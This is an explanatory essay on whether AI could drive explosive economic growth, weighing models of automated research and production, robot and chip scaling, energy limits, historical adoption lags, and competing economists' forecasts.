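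Simulation can replace an experiment when people know the laws governing the result and can calculate with them. This is why engineers can test aircraft wings on computers. Nobody has equations that predict all the side effects of a new drug in a human body, and a model that learns these effects needs data from experiments.

Choosing experiments better may help more. If one candidate in ten works and a team tests one a year, it waits ten years on average for a success. If AI raises the odds to one in three, the average wait falls to three years, even though each test takes as long as before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews research on using AI to rank molecules or materials before anyone tests them. The evidence is mixed. AI has sped up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in companies with enough expertise to discard its false leads.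 After AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect the benefits to vary by field, since biology has plenty of data to learn from while physics has relatively few unexplained results.

A fixed delay lowers the growth rate only when each step depends on the result of the last. If every drug takes ten years to test, but a hundred times as many drugs enter testing at once, a hundred times as many results come out ten years later. This process would be limited by the number of patients and laboratories rather than by the delay. But suppose engineers must run a reactor for five years before they can design its successor, and each generation is 20 percent better. Reactors then improve by less than 4 percent a year, no matter how many machine researchers work on them. Ord made a similar point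 about the time it takes to train AI systems. Machine researchers could speed up such a field only by shortening the test or making a bigger improvement each time.

### Does the past apply to machine researchers?

All these estimates come from a world without machine researchers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that an economist of ten years ago would have recognised almost every part of Jones and Tonetti's model. The model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own improvement. AI might also change the numbers that the model takes from the past. For example, research might get harder more slowly if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

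Coey also expects companies to direct innovation at the bottlenecks, because that is where they can make the most money. This is true, but firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects those efforts. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate input, but they would make little difference unless they could do many new tasks, since the model already lets machines replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply enough. Coey's argument is strongest as a criticism of the assumed pace of automation, because earlier machines mostly took over tasks one at a time, whereas a general AI system could take over many at once.

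The elasticity seems less likely to change, because it depends mostly on the tasks rather than on who does them. A drug needs both a good design and a safety test, even if machines do both.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The supply of robots can grow in a way that the supply of people cannot, so a task that robots can do need not stay scarce. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti accept the principle, since growth explodes in their own model once machines do every essential task. But they disagree about the timing, and expect people to go on caring for confused dementia patients, rewiring old buildings and teaching young children for at least several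 decades. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid growth of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer. The assumption that physical work will follow is the least certain step in the argument.

The elasticity stops mattering only if every remaining scarce input can multiply quickly. If energy supplies or slow experiments cannot keep up, a low elasticity still limits growth, even with no people involved. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to replace human labour as the main constraint after 2030.

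A task left to humans holds back machine researchers only if their research depends on it. If parents insist on human teachers, teaching will take up a growing share of spending and slow the measured growth of the economy. But making chips doesn't depend on teaching children, so machines could go on designing and building more machines.

### What evidence would decide it?

The most direct evidence would come from experiments on research itself. Benjamin Jones proposes varying the amount of each input and measuring the effect on results. For example, a funder could give some laboratories unlimited AI analysis but no extra time on their instruments, and give others the same analysis plus more instrument time. If the first group kept pace with the second, analysis would be a good substitute for experiments. If the first group's progress soon levelled off, the elasticity of substitution between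 the two would be low. The elasticity could differ between chemistry and software, so a single estimate would not be enough to describe all research.

Economists could also measure the rate of automation from company records instead of a chatbot's estimates. ChatGPT estimated that people still did 19 percent of the tasks in private business in 2023. Half of those tasks would be automated by about 2064 at the historical rate, or by about 2030 if AI raised the rate to 10 percent a year. A few years of good data could distinguish the two rates, as long as the measure separated tasks that machines cannot do from tasks that firms have been slow to automate.

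Drug development is a more specific test, because companies record when each drug enters and leaves each stage. If AI shortens drug design but trials take as long and fail as often as before, trials are still holding back drug development. If many more candidates succeed in trials, better selection of candidates is making up for the slow trials, and an elasticity estimated from past data would understate what machine researchers can do.

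## Is automating research enough, or must production be automated too?

Faster research raises output only when someone builds what it designs. People still run factories, lay cables and put up buildings, so an economy could have millions of machine researchers and still turn their ideas into goods at a human pace. Machines could instead take over production and leave research to people. In growth models, automating production is the more reliable cause of faster growth, but it requires machines that can do physical work, and current machines are still bad at it.

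### Machines that build machines

At present, adding machines soon leaves too few people to operate them. In a common textbook model where capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, while twice as many machines wear out each year. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

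Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do, including making more machines. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

Here Y is yearly output, K is the value of all the machines, and A is how much output a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, capital and output both grow at

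growth rate = s × A − d

Twice as many machines now produce twice as much, so growth never runs down, even if nobody has another new idea. Its speed depends on the numbers. American output was 29 trillion dollars in 2024, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the country's capital stock at 70 trillion, which makes A about 0.4. The table assumes that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year:

| Yearly output per dollar of machines (A) | Share of output reinvested (s) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
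|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.4 | 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 20% | 11% | 7 years |
| 1.6 | 20% | 27% | 3 years |
| 1.6 | 50% | 75% | 15 months |

A fully automated economy with today's A and an ordinary rate of saving would grow at an unremarkable 3 percent. If 10 percent of the machines wore out each year, the economy would shrink. Machines that can replace workers bring explosive growth only if they can also build copies of themselves quickly or their owners reinvest much more than people do now.

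*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind and concludes that automating production would, by itself, robustly bring a dramatic rise in growth, except when capital reproduces very slowly or people save almost nothing. The first row of the table suggests that this exception is closer to applying than "robustly" implies. The paper also gives a reason to expect A to rise. Labour is now the scarce input, so inventors make the most money by making workers more productive. Once machines can do all the work, the profitable inventions will be those that make machines cheaper or quicker to build. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate again, as in the third and fourth rows. How long a doubling takes depends on research, and at the old TFP growth rate of 1.25 percent a year, it takes 56 years.

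Erdil and Besiroglu reach a more dramatic result by estimating the cost of a machine worker. A much-cited estimate is that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, the chips and electricity to match one worker would cost about $15,000, far less than an American worker produces in a year. In their model, saving 20 percent of output is then enough for growth of 30 percent a year, even without technological progress. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also within the range of estimates, they think explosive growth is unlikely until computing gets cheaper.

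Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and estimates that a thousandfold increase in production would lower it to about $10,000. If every machine worker needed a body, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give growth of about 7 percent at the higher price and 21 percent at the lower one, before allowing for wear. Plenty of work needs no body, so the average cost per worker would be lower, but the price of robots still affects growth at least as much as the price of the AI itself.

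Automation could also arrive without any improvement in robots. Suppose a machine able to do any job costs a million dollars a year to run, and the workers it could replace earn $50,000. Nobody would buy it at first, but if wages grow by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, it becomes cheaper than the workers after about 150 years. Trammell and Korinek infer that if such machines are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. But wages would have to keep rising for that long, and the shrinking supply of human researchers makes that doubtful.

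Growth could speed up even if machines did not replace people everywhere. They might take over only the making of machines, while consumer industries still need workers and capital still earns a third of the income there. If the stock of machines then grew by 15 percent a year, consumption would grow by 5 percent, a remarkable rate, but only a third of the rate for machines. If machines were poor substitutes for workers in consumer industries, consumption would grow even more slowly.

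### Machine researchers in an economy that people run

Trammell and Korinek are less sure about automating research alone. They assume that machines do the research but production still needs people. Better technology then raises output, and the extra output pays for more machine researchers. With the usual estimates of how fast research gets harder, this feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population's growth rate to half. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology's growth rate rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If the population is constant, growth still fades away.

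Automating research alone could still accelerate growth temporarily. If AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world now. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American output, so the economy could put far more into it before running short of people to build the chips. During the acceleration, AI researchers might work out how to automate production. Trammell and Korinek consider this a likely way for a temporary acceleration to become permanent. It would depend on whether good robots are developed before the rising difficulty of research ends the acceleration.

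Two other obstacles have little to do with how hard ideas are to find. The first is that companies learn a great deal from making and selling things, and machine researchers, however many there are, can't analyse experience that companies haven't had yet. The second is that inventions could stop being profitable too soon. A company that invents a better product earns money from it until a rival invents a better one. If that happens after a month instead of ten years, the invention may never repay its cost, and companies will invest less in research. This seems a weaker obstacle than the lack of experience, because machine researchers would also make each invention cheaper, and governments already pay for research that earns no profit.

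Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also doubts that research can be divided among ever more researchers, but concludes that automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion.

### How progress in one field feeds another

Both the pessimistic and the optimistic results treat research as a single activity. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that form an innovation network. Research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

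Growth becomes explosive in the model if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In technological feedback, advances in one research sector help another, whose advances then help the first. In economic feedback, research raises output, and a richer economy can pay for more research.

Fields that would each slow down alone can speed up together. Suppose, for example, that a doubling of software quality adds enough research effort to support 0.6 of a further doubling in software at the same pace. That is an r of 0.6, so software progress slows if it depends on software alone. Suppose also that chips have an r of 0.6, and that each doubling in one field supports half a doubling in the other. When both double, each field gets enough research effort for 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 further doublings, so both accelerate.

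The economic loop is easiest to see with one kind of technology. If capital has an exponent α in production, doubling technology first doubles output. The extra output buys more machines, which raise output again, and so on until it has risen by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − α)). With α at one third, that is a factor of 2.8. If machines do all the research, research effort rises by the same factor, and growth becomes explosive when

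r / (1 − α) > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32 for the whole economy, so α would have to exceed 0.68, as Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate. Capital already earns about 35 percent of income, so reaching that threshold would require machines to do work that now earns people about half of their income. With Ekerdt and Wu's correction for researchers' ability, r is about 0.6 and α would only have to exceed 0.4, so a modest amount of automation in production would be enough.

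The best answer is that once machines do all the research, production need only be automated beyond some threshold. That threshold could be near or far, depending on the value of r, which economists have not established.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, it produced a singularity within six years. This result depends more on the full automation of software research than on the 5 percent elsewhere. If people still did a fifth of software research and each task counted in proportion to its share, an r of 1.2 for software would fall to 0.96, below the threshold. If the remaining tasks were weak links, r would fall further, so the result also depends on automation spreading across tasks quickly enough to overcome them.

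The trends behind the simulation are also an assumption, because estimates of r for AI software are so uncertain. The six years also leave hardly any time for building. A new factory outside China usually takes two years or more to build, so three built one after another, each using what engineers learned from the last, would fill the whole period. The simulation is good evidence that feedback between fields can make a large difference, but much weaker evidence about timing.

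### Land, energy and the speed of building

One objection is that machines that build machines still need sites, power and metal. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that much energy and land is still available. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. (Trammell and Korinek put the figure above 5,000.) Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Trammell and Korinek add that rare-earth metals, widely used in electronics, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so miners could keep supplying them with enough energy.

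If output grew by 30 percent a year and used resources no more efficiently than now, it would need all habitable land after 16 years and a thousand times today's energy after 26. Limits on land and energy would therefore not prevent explosive growth from starting, but would stop it within a generation.

In practice the margin is smaller, because solar panels would cover only a small part of the planet. If they covered 1 percent of the Earth's surface, about three times the area now built up, and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would supply only about ten times present energy use, even on the more generous estimate. Growth of 30 percent a year would reach that limit in nine years. Nuclear power and better efficiency would allow growth to continue for longer. An economy ten times larger would still be an enormous change, though much smaller than the word "singularity"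 usually suggests.

Growth can continue even when a resource is scarce. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work, technology improves steadily, and natural resources earn a fixed share of income. Output then grows at the rate of technological progress divided by that share. Resources now earn less than 5 percent of income, so with 1.25 percent technological progress, output would grow at least 25 percent a year. If their share were 20 percent, it would grow about 6 percent a year.

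The result depends on energy and materials taking a low share of income. Land's share did not always stay low in England before coal. Energy is hard to replace quickly but easier to replace over decades. Trammell and Korinek suspect that resources have stayed cheap only because people kept inventing ways to get more out of them. If machines multiplied faster than those inventions arrived, energy and materials would take a growing share of income and growth would slow.

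In the first decades, the speed of building may matter more than the total supply of any resource. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and has at times reached about 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reason that explosive growth requires only twice that peak rate, and that AI would help with the building. In their model, delays of a few years between investing and producing lower the growth rate only slightly. China's example is encouraging but not quite parallel, because Chinese companies could copy factories and buy machines that already existed elsewhere, and millions of people left farms to work in the new factories.

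Erdil and Besiroglu also use a rule of thumb to estimate the chance that a new obstacle will appear before economic growth becomes ten times faster. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the age of farming, and one new obstacle, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. From this they calculate a 40 percent chance of another, though the estimate is based on only one past obstacle. They lower the figure after looking at land, energy and capital in detail, and judge it unlikely that scarce inputs will block explosive growth.

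### Robots in 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial of a humanoid robot in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. It worked on a live production line and corrected gaps in the trays without help. But this was one narrow task, and small error rates add up in longer ones. A job of 20 steps, each with a 96 percent chance of success, goes right only 44 percent of the time if the robot can't correct its mistakes.

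In simulated tests, whole jobs are harder for AI models than short tasks. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that appeared in late November, includes 16 complete jobs in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. When nine leading AI models controlled a simulated robot with a realistic body, none finished a single job, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report. When free-floating grippers replaced the body, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, finished five jobs. The same model completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks.

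Robots have particular trouble using their hands. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine could steer around packages in a warehouse, but none got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, they had the robot squeeze the box between its palms. DeepMind's own figures for the previous version of its robot model show the same weakness. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb and 36 percent for screwing one in.

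These tests mostly measure general-purpose models, which were not designed to move limbs. Anthropic found that such models do much better when they supervise a controller trained for the robot. The models are also slow. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that GPT-6 Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement.

Some of this is easy to improve. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6.2 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. New control software, with no change to the model, raised its success rate from five out of ten to ten out of ten and cut the average AI cost of an attempt from $164 to about $13. At four minutes an attempt, that is still nearly $200 an hour, far more than a person would charge for the same work.

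### How fast could robots and chips multiply?

If robots became good enough to do most manual work, factories would still have to make them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust that rate because the numbers are small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Manufacturers sold about 570,000 robotic arms, the established product, and that number was doubling only every eight years. The large majority of industrial robots in use today follow scripts or a human operator, as Epoch AI points out, so their number is a poor measure of how much labour flexible machines have replaced.

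Sudden demand can greatly speed up production. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Governments had ordered car factories to make weapons. Robot makers would not have that power, but they might have a much bigger market.

The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million reducers of one important type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current production would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. If demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would clearly be possible,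 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

The United States has about 165 million workers. Building that many robots at 10 million a year would take more than 16 years, though if each robot worked three shifts, matching the workforce would take about a third as long. If production doubled every year from that level, it would take less than five years even with single shifts. The start is therefore the slow part, and politics could prolong it. A car or robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, but the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

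Computing power is growing much faster than the number of useful robots. By an estimate Trammell and Korinek use, the total capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. If chips became four times as energy-efficient in that time, they would still need 16 times as much electricity, so power stations and transmission lines would have to be built very quickly, however much sunlight is available in principle.

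This growth does not yet come from capital reproducing itself. Part of it comes from better chips, and much of the rest comes from money and workers moved from other uses, which cannot continue indefinitely. Americans spent about half a trillion dollars on information-processing equipment in 2024. If that spending doubled every year, it would exceed the country's entire 2024 output within six years. Trammell and Korinek report that a study of robot and computer supply chains, with data up to 2025, found little sign of an explosion driven by machines making machines.

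Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, and mostly leave aside robots that build robots. Their figures suggest that final assembly would gain little from such robots at first, because making 10 million humanoids a year would take only 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, so each worker would already make at least 80 a year. To multiply without people, robots would also have to make the gears, mine the metals, build the power stations and repair all of it, and these are longer and more varied jobs than putting brackets in a tray.

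## Will AI pay off as slowly as earlier technologies did?

Earlier technologies took decades to put to work, and the continuity case starts from this history. Its defenders accept that AI may become extremely capable, but they expect companies, hospitals and governments to adopt it about as slowly as they adopted electricity and the computer. AI could then matter as much as either without making economic growth much faster than it was in the twentieth century.

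### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest economic effects will take decades to arrive. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable either.

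Their argument separates stages that discussions of AI often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. The products then spread as people adopt them and, later, change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the AI examples in this table:

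| Stage | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Principles of electromagnetism | Large language models |
| Innovation | Motors and lamps | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Factories swap a steam engine for a motor | People make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Engineers design factories around small motors | Software tailored to each user |

A proof of a famous theorem belongs in the first row. It reveals little about when hospitals will reorganise their wards.

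A good AI model can fail to become a useful product because it is capable but not reliable. A system is capable of a task if it can do it, and reliable if it does it correctly nearly every time. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to process an invoice, and an AI system gets 95 percent of invoices right. If checking takes three minutes and the employee redoes the failures, an invoice takes 3.5 minutes on average. If the errors are subtle and checking takes nine minutes, the average is 9.5 minutes, and the system is hardly worth using. Making the system accurate enough that nobody needs to check its work would then be more useful than enabling it to process harder invoices, but most AI tests measure whether systems can do harder tasks.

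The 2025 essay describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was then and much of people's work is controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The essay therefore leaves open whether AI will eventually begin a new growth phase, which could take decades to build up, as the last one did.

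Their position has since become more conditional. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A June essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues that AI won't replace even software engineers. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to test regularly whether it can do open-ended research. Their first experiments suggest it cannot.

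Kapoor and colleagues now also treat bottlenecks as something to work on. In medicine, for example, they ask whether simulated tests or different regulatory institutions could make clinical trials faster. People who doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases often point out that trials take years, without asking whether they could be shortened. The question is sensible, but it makes the forecast that AI will take decades to pay off less secure. If institutions cause most of the delay and people can reform them, past delays are a less reliable guide to future ones.

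### Electric motors and computers

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Paul David's work on the electric motor explains most of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected it to the machines. The machines had to stand in line with the shaft, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. Early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping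 the others.

But that required a new factory, and the old ones still worked. Suppose a new building costs a million dollars and would save 60,000 dollars a year. At 8 percent interest, the owner would pay 80,000 dollars a year to save 60,000. Once the old building wears out, the owner has to build something anyway. If the electric design costs 200,000 dollars more than a steam-powered one, the extra interest is only 16,000 dollars a year, well below the savings. Electrification therefore went about as fast as buildings wore out, however good the motors were.

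Computers followed the same pattern with a shorter delay. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but American productivity growth did not recover until the mid-1990s. Companies first had to change how they kept records, managed stock and divided up work. Such reorganisation lowers measured productivity before raising it. If a company of 100 people takes five of them off their usual jobs to redesign its procedures, output per worker falls by about 5 percent, even though their work is an investment.

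Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts electrification as a good guide because it helped economists predict the delayed gains from computers. But he gives equal weight to two other episodes. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, and the computer boom ended disappointingly early, after about ten years. So a long wait does not guarantee large gains. Someone who expected in 1995 that computers would repeat the pattern of electrification would have correctly predicted a boom, but would have expected it to last longer than it did.

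AI may avoid some of these delays but not others. Office workers can use it on the computers they already have, so they don't have to wait for buildings to wear out. But reorganising work, rewriting rules and working out who is responsible for mistakes could take as long as they did with earlier technologies. The delay for computers was about 15 years shorter than the delay for electricity, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

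### One formula, two forecasts

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Near the bottom of that range is a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a figure ten times as high. The formula is

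TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the cost

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
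| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect tasks worth $20 of every $100 of GDP, and that automation would be profitable in $4.60 worth of those tasks. Workers' pay makes up $2.46 of that, and saving 27 percent of it comes to 66 cents. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is higher because they chose a higher value for every input, and the differences multiply.

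The formula's result depends surprisingly little on how good AI becomes, and mostly on how many tasks it takes over. If AI did the tasks in Acemoglu's estimate at no cost, the saving would be 100 percent, but the gain would still be only 2.5 percent over ten years. Even if AI took over every task in Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent at no cost, the formula would give 34 percent over ten years, or about 3 percentage points a year. That estimate is very rough, because the formula is an approximation meant for small changes. Economists who use it will find it hard to arrive at double-digit annual growth, whatever they believe about the technology.

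In posts from October 2026 that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu called the capabilities of current models impressive. But he suspected AI companies of creating "distorted intelligence", which lacks the general-purpose, well-adapted character of real intelligence. If he is right, the share of tasks that AI can take over may stay low even as its best results become more impressive.

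The formula's main weakness is that it counts only savings on things people already do. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* that Acemoglu's gains look small because the model assumes AI will not do anything new. Someone using this method in 1882 to estimate the gains from electricity would have counted the savings on candles, lamp oil and steam engines but missed refrigerators, radio and the electric guitar.

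Faster research is missing too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and were surprised to find that even in their most extreme scenario it raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. The effect is small because physical tasks slow research down and extra ideas accumulate slowly. But they think this estimate is probably too low, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot produce explosive growth.

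### Would growth reach 5 percent or 15?

Dario Amodei has forecast economic growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), accept that AI capabilities may explode but expect growth of at most 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, so people at AI companies also disagree with each other about this.

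Part of their case is arithmetic. A growth rate sounds modest until one works out how rich it would make people:

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

Growth would also take time to rise. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 14 percent over the following ten to reach the level in the 10 percent row. Imas and Moll point out that after a slow start, growth must be even faster later to reach a given level of wealth in 2041. Forecasting 10 percent growth means expecting the economy to produce more than four times as much in 15 years, on average, across housing, meals, hospital care and everything else.

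Arithmetic alone doesn't rule this out, since China's economy grew at about that pace for decades. The other part of the case concerns what people will want to buy. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas suggests that human involvement will stay scarce in the relational sector, his term for goods and services that people value partly because a human took part, such as ballet. Suppose half of all spending goes to this sector, where productivity grows 1 percent a year, and machines raise productivity in the other half by 20 percent a year. Total growth starts at 10.5 percent. But as machine-made goods get cheaper, their share of spending may shrink, as it did for food and computers. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5, that share falls from 50 to about 22 percent in 15 years, and total growth falls to about 5 percent.

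The first supposition is the weak point. Patel doubts that people serving other people can ever be a large part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. People who buy steel, for example, don't have to care whether a human made it. If human services were only a tenth of spending at the start, growth in the same example would still be about 14.5 percent after 15 years.

Another argument concerns the supply of labour. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano accepts, for the sake of argument, a prediction that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He still thinks the jobs would not disappear, because many of them are messy. A project manager's reports, for instance, may be easy to automate, but the same person also notices that two departments have stopped speaking to each other. The company would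 still need to employ someone who understands the project.

Anthropic's own economists are less definite than its head. Korinek and colleagues work there, and they describe three scenarios for the United States without attaching probabilities to any of them:

| Scenario | Share of all tasks done with AI by 2030 | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
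| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 32% higher |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The growth rates are for a single year in the middle of a rapid change, so they don't imply that growth would stay at 5 or 15 percent once AI had spread through the economy. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. In their survey of 10,980 American adults, the median answers fit the substantial scenario.

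Other models produce faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth can pass 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. Forecasters tend to be far more cautious. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Of these groups, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year when asked to assume rapid AI progress.

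Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be different starting beliefs rather than different beliefs about AI. That seems plausible, because an economist who starts from two centuries of roughly 2 percent growth needs much more evidence to expect 15 percent than someone who starts from Roodman's accelerating curve.

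### Can AI help with its own adoption?

AI systems can already write the software that connects them to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to use them. Electric motors could not do the comparable work of redesigning factories. If most of the cost of adopting AI is skilled work of this kind, better AI makes adoption cheaper, and electrification is a poor guide to how long it will take. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that are slow to change. They would not need to reorganise, but winning customers would still take time.

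Some delays come from people and institutions rather than from a shortage of skilled work. A hospital with excellent software for planning its wards may still need its doctors to agree to the plan. Kapoor and colleagues mention that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some rules forbid AI from giving legal advice. An AI system could write a persuasive case for changing such a rule, but legislators would still have to vote on it. Competition also works slowly in medicine, education and government, where new organisations seldom replace old ones.

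The continuity case is weakest for AI research itself. AI companies adopt their own tools almost immediately, and they don't need anyone's permission to use one model to help build the next. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while most of the economy was still working out how to use models from two years earlier. Slow adoption would delay the explosion's effect on GDP, but would not prevent the explosion. The continuity case against an explosion therefore depends on a separate claim, that AI is still bad at open-ended research.

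### What the productivity figures show

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington research institute CSIS examines a period when American labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year. AI may have had little to do with that growth, since output per hour can rise simply because companies work their existing staff and equipment harder. After an adjustment for this, the apparent technology boom disappears, and a separate adjustment based on working hours gives the same result. CSIS also finds that the data look nothing like those from the years when companies built the internet.

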